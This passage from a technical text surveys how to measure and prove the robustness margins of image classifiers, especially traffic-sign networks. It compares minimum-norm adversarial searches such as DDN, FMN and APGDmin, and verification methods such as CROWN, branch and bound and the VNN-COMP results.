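DDN (decoupled direction and norm; Rony et al., 2019) sets the size of the change separately from its direction. At each step, the program follows the gradient towards misclassification, then rescales the total change to the current size limit, called the radius. It reduces the radius if the resulting image is misclassified and increases it otherwise. Over many steps, the image stays close to the decision boundary while the direction of the change improves, and the program reports the smallest change that caused a misclassification. FMN (fast minimum-norm; Pintor et al., 2021) extends the idea from L2 to other norms, including L∞.

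In the curved example, DeepFool's two jumps reach the boundary at a distance of 0.284 from the original image. A radius method can keep that length and turn the change towards the second pixel. At (−0.089, −0.270), which is equally far from the original, the gap is about −0.07, so the label has clearly changed and the program can reduce the radius. Repeating this leads to the nearest boundary point, at a distance of 0.268.

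The newest method of this kind is APGDmin, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) derived in *Adversarial Frontiers* from APGD (auto-projected gradient descent), an attack that searches for a misclassified image within a fixed distance of the original. APGDmin takes its first radius from the linear margin formula. After each success it shrinks the radius towards the smallest distance found so far, and after each failure it expands the radius. At set checkpoints it may also halve its step size and restart from the closest misclassified image.

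A tester can also use any fixed-distance attack to search for the margin by running it repeatedly at different distances. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts from an L2 distance of 1 or an L∞ distance of 1/255. It doubles the distance after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then bisects the interval between them. The attack failed at the lower end of this interval, but that does not prove the margin is larger.

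### Bisection along the gradient

The approach that requires the least computation calculates a single direction and never corrects it. Brau and colleagues take the gradient of the gap at x, draw a straight line from x in the opposite direction, and find where the line crosses the boundary. The only unknown is the distance t along the line.

In the curved example the direction is (−0.6, −0.8), and the gap at distance t is 1.2 − 5t + 3.6t². At t = 0.4 the gap is −0.224, so the boundary lies before that. The gap is 0.344 at t = 0.2, 0.024 at 0.3, and −0.109 at 0.35. Continuing to halve the interval leads to t ≈ 0.309, which is 15% above the true margin. Each halving takes one forward pass and no gradient.

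On a real network, the line may cross the boundary several times, and bisection may settle on a later crossing. Brau and colleagues reduce this risk by testing a series of distances, each half the previous one, and starting bisection from the shortest one that changes the label. With several classes, they either search along the gradient for the highest-scoring rival class only, which is fast, or search along one line for each rival class and keep the shortest distance.

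### Which searches find the closest pictures

Older comparisons of these methods are hard to trust because each used different networks, compute limits and software. Cinà and colleagues gave 102 implementations the same limit of 2,000 passes per image, recorded the smallest distance any of them found for each image, and scored every method against those distances.

The score is (D − a)/(D − m), where D is the largest record distance for a network, m is the average record distance, and a is the average distance that a method finds, with anything above D counted as D. A method that matches every record scores 100%, but a method can also score high when its distances are considerably too long. For example, if D is 4 and m is 1, a method with an average of 1.3 scores 90%, although its distances are on average 30% too long.

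The table shows L2 scores in percent for five networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the best implementation of each method. ALMA was developed from the penalty methods and adjusts the penalty during a single run.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN | ALMA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Trained on attacked pictures, with extra data | 50.0 | 95.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
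| Trained to resist unseen kinds of attack | 27.1 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 62.5 | 96.6 |
| Trained for provable robustness | 58.0 | 60.3 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| Misleading gradients | 1.2 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 37.6 | 95.8 |

DDN and APGD tie for the best L2 average over the five networks, at 92.9%. ALMA beats both on two networks but does badly on two others. For L∞, two variants of APGD lead with 97.6% and 97.5%. No method is best in every case, which suggests running several and keeping the shortest distance found for each image.

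Scionis and colleagues did this systematically. They chose their combinations on 17 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per picture, the combinations scored on average 99.56% in L2 and 99.57% in L∞, measured against the records of their whole pool of methods. These are now the tightest general-purpose upper bounds:

- For L2, the combination is ALMA, APGDmin and PDGD, another method that adjusts its penalty during the run. PDGD receives about half of the passes.
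- For L∞, it is APGDmin, a single run of FMN, and PDPGD, a close relative of PDGD.

AutoAttack, the standard suite for measuring robust accuracy at one fixed perturbation size, is still competitive in L∞. At its usual sizes, it lowered the robust accuracy of the 13 test networks by an average of 0.2 percentage points more than the new combination did. But it does not return a distance for each image. Its ranking of networks also depends on the chosen size. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 size, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places.

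The records in both studies are upper bounds, so a score near 100% means that a method comes close to the best known distances, which may still exceed the true margins. This also limits comparisons between networks. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if its distances after 4,000 passes are already shorter than those of an established network after 12,000. More searching can only shorten the new network's distances, but it could also shorten the established network's. Proving that the established network has larger margins would require lower bounds on them.

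Neither study includes traffic signs. These combinations would be a sensible starting point for GTSRB, but a tester should check on a sample of signs which methods contribute.

### Distances on German traffic signs

Brau and colleagues made such a comparison for older methods. They trained MicronNet, a compact network for 48-by-48 colour images, on about 39,000 GTSRB images with small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. The trained network mislabels 1.2% of the test set. For each test image, they ran the penalty search, DDN and DeepFool, and took the shortest of the three L2 distances as the reference.

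| Search | Mean L2 distance | Above the reference | Evaluations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest of three (reference) | 1.204 | | |
| Penalty search | 1.262 | 5% | about 34,800 |
| DDN | 1.343 | 12% | 1,000 |
| DeepFool | 1.516 | 26% | about 3 per class |
| Bisection, one line per rival | 1.667 | 38% | about 17 per class |
| Bisection, highest rival only | 2.221 | 84% | about 17 |

An evaluation is usually a forward and a backward pass together, though bisection needs only one backward pass per line. With 43 classes, DeepFool therefore uses about 130 evaluations per sign. DDN uses nearly eight times as many and shortens the mean distance by 11%. The penalty search uses 35 times as many as DDN and shortens it by another 6%, but its mean is still above the reference, so on some signs a search using far fewer evaluations found a closer point. The choice of rival also matters, since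 bisecting along a line for every rival, instead of only the one with the highest score, shortens the mean distance by a quarter.

The averages cover 5,485 pictures, or 43% of the test set. Brau and colleagues kept a picture only if the network labels it correctly, the algorithms converged, and its reference distance is below 2.0. The figure of 1.204 is therefore an average over the more fragile decisions, and the average over all correctly labeled signs would probably be much larger.

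The distance of 1.204 is measured in the standardised pixel values that the network receives, not on the scale from 0 to 1. If every value had a standard deviation of 0.25, it would correspond to 0.30 on that scale, about the same as changing all 6,912 values by one grey level. Because the searches in this study may leave the valid range of pixel values, the nearest misclassified image within that range may be further away.

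### When the gradient gives bounds on both sides

Bisection is the least accurate search in the table, but Brau and colleagues prove something about it that nobody had proved for the others. Let d be the L2 margin and t the distance to the boundary along the gradient. For any chosen factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a radius σ such that every picture closer to the boundary than σ satisfies

d ≤ t ≤ ρd.

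The left half holds because the line ends on the boundary and d is the distance to the nearest boundary point. For the right half, two things can make t longer than d. The gradient at x may point away from the shortest path by an angle α, which lengthens the path to d/cos α if the boundary is flat. The boundary may also curve away from x. If it recedes by at most β × d, the path is no longer than (1 + β)d/cos α. Brau and colleagues set β to cos 2α. Since 1 + cos 2α = 2 cos² α, the limit becomes 2 cos α × d, so ρ = 2 cos α. An angle of 45° gives ρ = √2 but requires a flat boundary, while an angle of 0° gives ρ = 2 and allows a curved boundary but requires the gradient to point exactly along the shortest path.

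Both conditions hold close to a smooth boundary, because the gradient turns little and the boundary bends little over a short distance. How close the image must be depends on the network. Brau and colleagues show that ρ ≈ 1.461 gives the best guaranteed compromise, with a radius of at least about 0.13 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest curvature there. A linear classifier has zero curvature, so its radius is infinite.

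If the radius were known, one line per rival would give a lower bound on the margin of any picture. A picture within the radius has a margin of at least t/ρ, and a picture outside it has a margin of at least σ, so the smaller of these two values is always a lower bound. In the curved example, t/ρ is 0.309/1.461 ≈ 0.21, which is below the true margin of 0.268.

Nobody can compute the smallest gradient and the largest curvature of a deep network over a whole region of image space, so Brau and colleagues estimate the radius from data. They take a random 60% of the test images and find the smallest reference distance at which t exceeds ρ times that distance. On GTSRB, the estimated radius is 0.58 for ρ = 1.461 and 0.87 for ρ = 2. If the bisection follows only the highest-scoring rival, the radius for ρ = 1.461 drops to 0.15.

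The theorem is proven, but the value 0.58 is estimated from a sample, so t/ρ is not a proven lower bound for the deployed network. An image outside the sample may break the inequality at a smaller distance. The reference distances are also only upper bounds on the true margins, so t may be a larger multiple of the margin than it appears, and a violation may go unnoticed. Both errors make the estimated radius too large. The theorem also assumes a smooth function, whereas most modern networks are piecewise linear and have kinks. Brau and colleagues argue that such a network approximates a smooth function, but the radius is then that of the smooth function, not of the network itself.

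Their own results show that 0.58 is slightly too large. Of the 745 signs with a reference distance of at most 0.58, four (0.54%) had a t/ρ that equalled or exceeded the reference distance. For these signs, the searches had already found a misclassified point at or within the supposed lower bound. In a separate test, Brau and colleagues ran four attacks limited to a size of t/ρ, and none succeeded on a GTSRB sign within the radius. Those attacks did not include the penalty search, which may be why they missed the exceptions. On CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of clothing, a few attacks succeeded within the estimated radius.

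### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues' sampling method, CLEVER, estimates the steepest slope near a picture and uses it to estimate a lower bound on the margin. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) describes the steps. The program draws random points in a ball around the picture, computes the length of the gradient at each, groups the points into batches and keeps the largest length from each. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This is a standard curve for the largest values in samples from a quantity with an upper limit. The upper end of the fitted curve is the estimate of the steepest slope.

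If there are too few samples, the estimated margin is likely to be too high, because the steepest slope may occur in a tiny part of the ball that no sample hits, and the slope is then underestimated. In the two-pixel example, the gap is 1.2 and the slope is 5, so the margin is 0.24, but an estimated slope of 3 would give a "lower bound" of 0.4.

Brau and colleagues compared CLEVER with t/ρ on the 745 signs near the boundary, allowing each method at most 20 evaluations per class. CLEVER's estimate was not below the reference distance on 66.6% of the signs, against 0.5% for t/ρ. The recommended setting for CLEVER is 500 batches of 1,024 samples, or 512,000 gradient evaluations, which is 25,600 times as many. The experiment therefore shows that CLEVER is unsuitable for a quick check, but gives little evidence of how it performs at its normal setting. The choice of signs also favours t/ρ, because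 Brau and colleagues had used the same test set to estimate the radius within which t/ρ works, 0.58.

Siedel and colleagues combine CLEVER with two searches. For each picture, they keep the shorter of the two distances the searches find, and they use the longest distance in the set as the radius for CLEVER's samples. They report that the searches worked well and that CLEVER fell short of their expectations.

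### How a search fails

A search that misses the nearest misclassified image still returns a distance, but that distance is larger than the true margin and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. A common cause is a flat gradient. Suppose the gap at x is 1.2 and falls with an average slope of 5 toward the boundary, but x lies on a small plateau where the slope is only 0.05. DeepFool's first jump is then 1.2/0.05 = 24 units long, when 0.24 would have been enough.

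Such a plateau may come from running the search on the softmax probabilities. The "80" sign of Huang and colleagues had a softmax confidence of 0.999964. If there were only two classes, the gap between their raw scores would be about 10.2. A linear step based on the probabilities, which are almost flat at this confidence, would be sized to lower that gap by nearly 13,900, more than 1,300 times too much. The search should therefore use the raw scores. A tester can check for this problem by printing the gradients, which will be close to zero for very confident decisions.

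Other networks have gradients that are large but misleading. Cinà and colleagues include one that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, so the scores jump and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the scores nearby. On this network, one implementation of DeepFool always found a misclassified picture but scored only 0.9%, because the pictures it found were much too far away. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes a search that was among the best on several of the other networks, but its original implementation scored only 1.4% on this one. APGD scored 95.8%, but all the records come from methods that use gradients, so there may be closer misclassified pictures that none of them found. Scionis and colleagues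 acknowledge that their own pool has the same weakness and does not faithfully evaluate networks that hide their gradients.

One can check a gradient search by looking for closer misclassified pictures without using gradients. One way is to draw a straight line from the sign to each of its nearest differently labelled neighbours and bisect to find where the label changes. Another is to add random noise of the same length as the change that the gradient search found. A third is Square, an attack included in AutoAttack, which tries random changes to the picture and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. If any of these crude methods finds a closer misclassified picture, the gradient search has failed on that sign, and its results on the other signs are suspect too.

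Local minima are harder to notice, because the search converges, but to the wrong part of the boundary. In the earlier linear example with several rivals, the highest-scoring rival was 0.24 away and another was only 0.20 away. A search that always pushes towards the highest-scoring rival ends at 0.24, and more steps will not improve the result. Scionis and colleagues therefore add five random starting points and separate runs towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. GTSRB has few enough classes that a tester could run the search towards all 42 wrong ones on a sample of signs. If different starts lead to very different distances for the same sign, even the shortest is probably not the minimum.

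If the search took too few steps, the distances it finds will keep falling when the tester allows more. In the study by Scionis and colleagues, raising the limit from 4,000 to 12,000 passes increased the average L2 score from 98.83% to 99.56%. A tester can keep doubling the limit on a few dozen signs and stop when the distances no longer change by an amount that matters for the required margin. Stable distances rule out only a lack of steps, since a search stuck in a local minimum also stops improving.

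Faulty or unsuitable software can produce all of these symptoms. Siedel and colleagues found that the DeepFool implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, returned loose distances. The library's versions of projected gradient descent continue after the label changes until they reach the maximum permitted distance, so the reported distance reflects the tester's setting and not the picture. On the strongest network in *AttackBench*, with no limit on the size of the change, one library's version of this attack misled the classifier on 9.5% of the pictures and another's on 100%. Without such a limit, a search can turn any sign into any other, so a success rate below 100% always points to a fault in the search. Some programs also return the last picture they tried instead of the closest misclassified one. It is safest to record every misclassified picture during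 the run, put the closest through the complete classifier again, and calculate its distance from the original independently.

These checks catch some bad searches, but a search can pass them and still overestimate the margin. A tester therefore also needs cases where the true margin is known. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier to construct misclassified images and prove that no closer ones exist. A tester can train a small traffic-sign network, compute some margins this way, and measure how far the search overshoots them. Croce and Hein point out that exact methods do not scale to large networks, so this comparison may not be possible on the vehicle's network, where the overshoot may be larger.

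## Proving that no closer image is misclassified

A search can miss a misclassified image within a distance r of the original picture. A verifier tries to check every image within that distance at once. It takes the network, the picture and r, and returns either a proof that the network gives all of these images the picture's label or an image that it labels differently. Verification researchers call the first result "unsat", because no image satisfies the conditions for a misclassification, and the second "sat". If the verifier runs out of time, the answer remains unknown.

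Measuring a margin takes several runs of the verifier, each at a different perturbation size. The largest size proved safe is the lower bound on the margin. If the verifier proves a decision safe at 2 grey levels and finds a counterexample at 5, runs at 3 and 4 may narrow the range. The Leiden group measured the critical ε of German traffic signs this way.

### Why exact answers are costly

Most modern networks consist largely of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs ReLU(a), which is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on (a above 0) and which are off, the scores are linear functions of the pixels and the problem is easy. But n units have 2ⁿ on-off combinations, and a proof must cover every one that occurs within the region.

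For ReLU networks, deciding whether a closer image is misclassified is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds one or shows that none exists. Such a method would also quickly solve many other hard problems, including 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C".

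*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a test by Edoardo Manino that turns such lists into networks with one hidden layer. The variables become inputs between 0 and 1. A unit such as ReLU(C − A − B) can represent the clause above, since it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable detect values strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an input with the required output is then equivalent to solving the 3-SAT problem. Four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 networks, each with up to 100 variables, so not every NP-complete question is slow to answer in practice. However, no known method stays fast on all such questions as the networks grow.

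### Interval bounds

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to compare the methods of proof. The picture is x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and the network computes

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- score gap = h₁ + h₂ − 0.3.

At this picture both units output 0.5, so the gap is 0.7.

The simplest proof calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. Suppose each pixel may change by up to ε. The lowest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is (1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 0.5 − 2ε. The lowest possible value of x₁ + x₂ − 1 is (1 − ε) + (0.5 − ε) − 1, which is also 0.5 − 2ε. The gap is therefore at least 2 × (0.5 − 2ε) − 0.3 = 0.7 − 4ε. This is positive when ε is below 0.175, so no L∞ change smaller than that can alter the decision.

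The proof is valid, but the true margin is twice as large as the one it guarantees. The bound for the first unit assumes that x₂ has risen by ε, while the bound for the second assumes that it has fallen by ε, which can't both happen in the same picture. Interval bounds don't account for the pixels that units share, and in a deep network they lose precision this way at every layer. Multiplying the steepest slopes of the layers gives the same result here, since each unit can change by 2ε and their sum by 4ε, and 0.7/4 = 0.175.

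Computing interval bounds takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Some training methods also include these bounds in the training objective, which produces networks on which simple proofs succeed more often.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the pixels. It bounds each unit by linear functions instead of by two numbers, so that opposite effects of the same pixel can cancel. The verifier first needs a range for the sum a that enters each unit, from a lowest value l to a highest value u. If l is positive, the unit is always on and ReLU(a) equals a. If u is negative, the output is always 0. If the range includes 0, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses its output between two lines:

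- from below, α × a, where α can be any number from 0 to 1
- from above, u × (a − l)/(u − l), the straight line between the outputs at the two ends of the range.

The verifier then works backwards from the score gap. It replaces each unit that raises the gap with that unit's lower line, and each unit that reduces the gap with its upper line.

In the example both units raise the gap, so only the lower lines matter. With α = 1, the bound is ReLU(a) ≥ a, and

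gap ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.3 = 2x₁ − 1.3.

The second pixel cancels out. Since x₁ is at least 1 − ε, the gap is at least 0.7 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.35. The gap is 0 at the picture (0.65, 0.5), which is exactly 0.35 away, so no larger margin can be proved and 0.35 is the true margin.

The choice of α matters once units are unstable. At ε = 0.3, both sums range from −0.1 to 0.8, because x₁ cannot rise above 1. With α = 1 the gap is at least 0.1, which proves the decision is safe. With α = 0.5 the bound becomes x₁ − 0.8, which can be as low as −0.1, and with α = 0 it is −0.3. These two bounds are also correct, but they are too low to prove the decision is safe. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all unstable units by gradient ascent to raise the bound as far as possible.

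Linear bounds are rarely exact for a real network. If a later layer subtracted h₁ instead of adding it, the verifier would need the upper line, which at a = 0 equals 0.8 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.09 although the unit outputs 0. These errors add up over thousands of units. They also widen the ranges l to u in the next layer, which makes more units unstable there. A larger ε has the same effect, so a verifier may prove a decision safe in a second at one ε and fail at a slightly larger one.

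### Mixed-integer programming

An exact method gives each unstable unit a variable z that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Four linear conditions then force the unit's output h to equal ReLU(a):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u × z, h ≤ a − l × (1 − z).

If z is 1, the second and fourth conditions make h equal to a. If z is 0, the first and third make h equal to 0. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for such problems. The solver looks for the smallest gap in the region. If it is positive, the decision is safe. Otherwise, the solver has found a counterexample. In the example with ε = 0.4, the smallest gap is −0.1, which occurs at (0.6, 0.5) among other points.

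The tester can also have the solver find the smallest change that makes the gap at most 0. The size of that change is the margin, 0.35 in the example, and the solver finds it in a single run.

The running time depends heavily on how many units are unstable and how tight their ranges are. A stable unit needs no z, so tight bounds from CROWN make the program smaller. Even then, the method is usually practical only for small networks.

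### Branch and bound

When the bounds don't settle a question, branch and bound splits it into smaller ones. The verifier computes a bound for each part, sets aside the parts with a positive gap, and splits the rest again until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

One way to divide the region is by pixel value. At ε = 0.3, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8, and the interval bound for the whole region is only −0.3. Where x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.35, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.35, so the gap is at least 0.05. The parts from 0.35 to 0.425 and from 0.425 to 0.5 each have a gap of at least 0.025. The upper half of the range mirrors the lower, so with six parts, the same crude bounds that failed at 0.175 without the division prove that no image within 0.3 is misclassified.

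Dividing by pixel value suits networks with few inputs. A 64-by-64 colour sign has 12,288 values, and halving the range of each one once would create 2 to the power 12,288 parts. For images, verifiers therefore usually divide by whether an unstable unit is on or off, with one branch for each case.

Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit at ε = 0.3. In the branch where the unit is on, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, and the gap is again at least 2x₁ − 1.3, or 0.1. In the other branch h₁ is 0, and the linear bound is x₁ + x₂ − 1.3, which falls to −0.4 at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. That is lower than the bound before the split, but this picture does not belong to the branch, because x₁ − x₂ is 0.5 and the first unit is therefore on.

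The verifier has to use the condition that defines the branch, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. It can add β × (x₁ − x₂) to the bound for any β ≥ 0, and the bound remains valid because the added term is never positive in this branch. With β = 1, the bound becomes 2x₁ − 1.3 again and the branch is safe. The linear bound had already settled this small example without a split, but in large networks the β terms make splitting effective. β-CROWN adjusts them together with the slopes α, in a form that lets a graphics processor handle many branches at once.

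α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development Huan Zhang leads at the University of Illinois, combines these methods. It adds cutting planes, extra linear conditions that exclude impossible combinations of unit states, and it turns to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. Other verifiers use different shapes to enclose the possible values in each layer. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, for example, which also preserve some of the connections between units. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from programs for logic problems and learns from each failed branch which combinations it can skip.

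### DLV and DeepGame

A group led by the University of Oxford made early attempts to verify decisions about traffic signs by searching a finite set of pictures instead of bounding a continuous region. In DLV (Deep Learning Verification), Huang and colleagues raise or lower selected values by a fixed step, or leave them unchanged, and repeat this until the combinations cover the region. If no combination changes the label, the decision is safe under those steps. It is safe for every picture in the region only if the steps are minimal, meaning that no label change can go undetected between the two ends of a step. A step of one grey level satisfies this if the classifier receives whole grey levels, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is impractical.

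DLV therefore starts with coarser steps and refines them layer by layer. It translates the region into a region of values in the next hidden layer, searches there with steps that reproduce those of the previous layer, and continues towards the output. In a test on a network with two inputs, DLV compared the point (3.59, 1.11) with eight neighbours one unit away. All nine had the same label, although the region also contained points with a different label. DLV found such a point when it varied two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer.

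For large networks, DLV searches only part of each layer. It picks the values furthest from the layer's average, divides them into groups called features, and assumes it can vary the features independently. For one photograph of a street sign from ImageNet, it searched changes to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer, about 0.6%, and reported the decision safe. The result applies only to those values and steps. It is not a lower bound on the margin, because a change to the pixels may alter any of the other 99.4%.

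Huang and colleagues' GTSRB results are all misclassifications. Besides the two signs that became a "30", DLV altered a "go right" sign so that it was classified as "go straight". The altered stop sign is reported at an L2 distance of 0.19 and an L1 distance of 0.045. If these are averages per pixel value, as the figures for the "80" sign appear to be, the L2 distance without averaging is about 10.5. The largest change to any one value must then be at least 0.19²/0.045 ≈ 0.8, most of the range from dark to bright. A gradient search would probably find a much closer misclassified image.

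DeepGame, the later tool by Wu and colleagues, tests a grid of pictures and covers the pictures in between using a limit on how fast the gap can change. Suppose the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every picture in the region lies within a distance ρ of a grid point. If the gap is larger than L × ρ at every grid point, it is positive everywhere in the region.

In the two-pixel example, the steepest slope for L∞ is 2. With a grid spacing of 0.05, every picture lies within 0.025 of a grid point, so a gap above 0.05 at each point is enough. For ε = 0.3, the grid has 7 × 13 = 91 points and the smallest gap among them is 0.1, so the proof is complete. If the slope limit were 10, the required gap would be 0.25, and the same 91 results would not be enough. Wu and colleagues use this principle to derive error bounds for the margin. Because a tight slope limit is hard to estimate,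 they only assume that a limit exists and choose the grid spacing directly. The guarantee fails if that spacing is too coarse for the network's real slope.

A grid over thousands of pixel values has far too many points to check one by one. DeepGame treats the search as a game in which one player chooses a feature of the image and the other changes pixels within it. To find the margin, the two players cooperate to cause a misclassification with the smallest change. A randomised search of moves gives an upper bound on the margin, and a systematic search that extends the most promising short changes first gives a lower bound. Both bounds tighten as the program runs longer. The "go right or straight" sign that was classified as "go left or straight" at an L2 distance of 0.88 gives only an upper bound on that image's margin.

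### Traffic signs in the verification competition

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has run verifiers on the same questions and on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. In 2023, Postovan and Erașcu contributed their GTSRB test, and the 2025 and 2026 editions still used it. The test has 45 questions, which cover nine decisions at L∞ limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 grey levels. A verifier has up to 480 seconds per question.

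| Picture size | Correct on German signs | Correct on Belgian signs | Correct on Chinese signs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% | 1.78 million |
| 48 × 48 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% | 0.91 million |
| 30 × 30 | 81.54% | not given | not given | 1.01 million |

The Belgian and Chinese figures cover only the classes that those countries' collections share with GTSRB, 23 and 15 respectively.

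These networks are binarised, which saves memory and energy in a vehicle but makes proofs harder. Instead of ReLU, they use the sign function, which outputs +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one. When the sum is close to 0, a tiny change can make the output jump by 2, whereas a ReLU's output would barely change. Reducing ε therefore shrinks the uncertainty about an unstable ReLU unit, but that of an unstable sign unit stays the same until the unit becomes stable. As with decision trees, the jumps also rule out methods that rely on a slope limit.

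In 2026, no verifier proved the decision safe in any of the 45 questions. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, a tool called Vibecheck for 22, and PyRAT for one. The lack of proofs is mostly due to the networks' fragility, since no correct verifier could have proved those 36 decisions safe. A better verifier could have found proofs for at most nine of the questions.

The 36 counterexamples also limit the individual margins. Each of the nine decisions appears at five sizes, so seven decisions can have at most 35 counterexamples, and at least eight must have one within 15 grey levels. The three largest sizes can have at most 27 counterexamples, so at least nine must come from sizes 1 and 3. Each decision can have at most two of these, so at least five of the nine decisions fail within 3 grey levels. However, the test's description does not include a check that the networks label the original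 pictures correctly. Three random pictures have a 46% chance of including at least one that the 30-by-30 network already misclassifies, and such a picture could count as a counterexample without any change.

The list of individual results in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) marks many traffic-sign questions "unsat", the code for a proof, and records wrong answers by one tool. These entries are hard to reconcile with the 2026 results on the same networks. The organisers may have sampled different images, but the 2023 entries should not serve as proven margins unless someone repeats the runs.

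### How far verifiers reach

Early exact methods worked only on very small networks. Huang and colleagues describe one that handled six neurons and another, published in 2017, that handled 300 ReLU units. Their own network for handwritten digits had 630,016. The 300-unit networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and some of the original proofs took days or never finished. In 2026, three verifiers each settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

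In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, settled 1,551. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on image classifiers.

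| Networks | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three binarised networks, GTSRB | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Six networks trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

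Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the size of the network. VGG16 has 138 million parameters and receives 150,528 values per picture, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 decisions, although some of those proofs allowed only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but 77 questions about them remained open with changes limited to one grey level. The table understates how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary picture, because several of these tests leave out the easy pictures.

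Konstantin Kaulen measured the share of pictures with a proof that no image within the limit is misclassified. He did this over whole test sets for the six networks in the last row, allowing α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 83.54% of the pictures correctly and had proofs for 66.04% at a limit of 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58%. A wider version labelled 85.37% correctly but had proofs for only 60.28%, with 14.33% unresolved. At 8/255, similar networks had proofs for about 35% and labelled only about 57% correctly. These networks were trained with methods that make proofs easier, and a vehicle's classifier trained only for accuracy would probably have fewer proofs at the same limits.

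The 2025 edition used different tests, so its totals are not comparable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools were converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The 2026 winners used this approach again. For classifiers that verifiers cannot handle, randomised smoothing can provide a statistical guarantee, but only for a modified version of the classifier.

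### What a proof leaves out

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a verifier's proof is harder to check. The competition does not yet require a certificate that a second program could inspect, so a false proof may go undetected if no other tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The designers of this test had already removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

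Another test contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. On its 60 questions, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong result and NeuralSAT gave eight. A tester can likewise plant a few known counterexamples among the traffic signs, and repeat important proofs with a verifier that another group wrote.

**Floating-point arithmetic.** Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds every result, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of additions. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the required condition on one machine but not on another. When they also accepted counterexamples that came within one millionth of violating the condition, the number of wrong results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA. It rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which samples points and can report "unsat" without a proof.

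The organisers changed the rule for 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The changed picture must now lie exactly within the permitted region. If the network's output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other verifiers, a tester can ask for a proof that the gap stays above a small positive number, larger than any plausible rounding error, instead of above 0.

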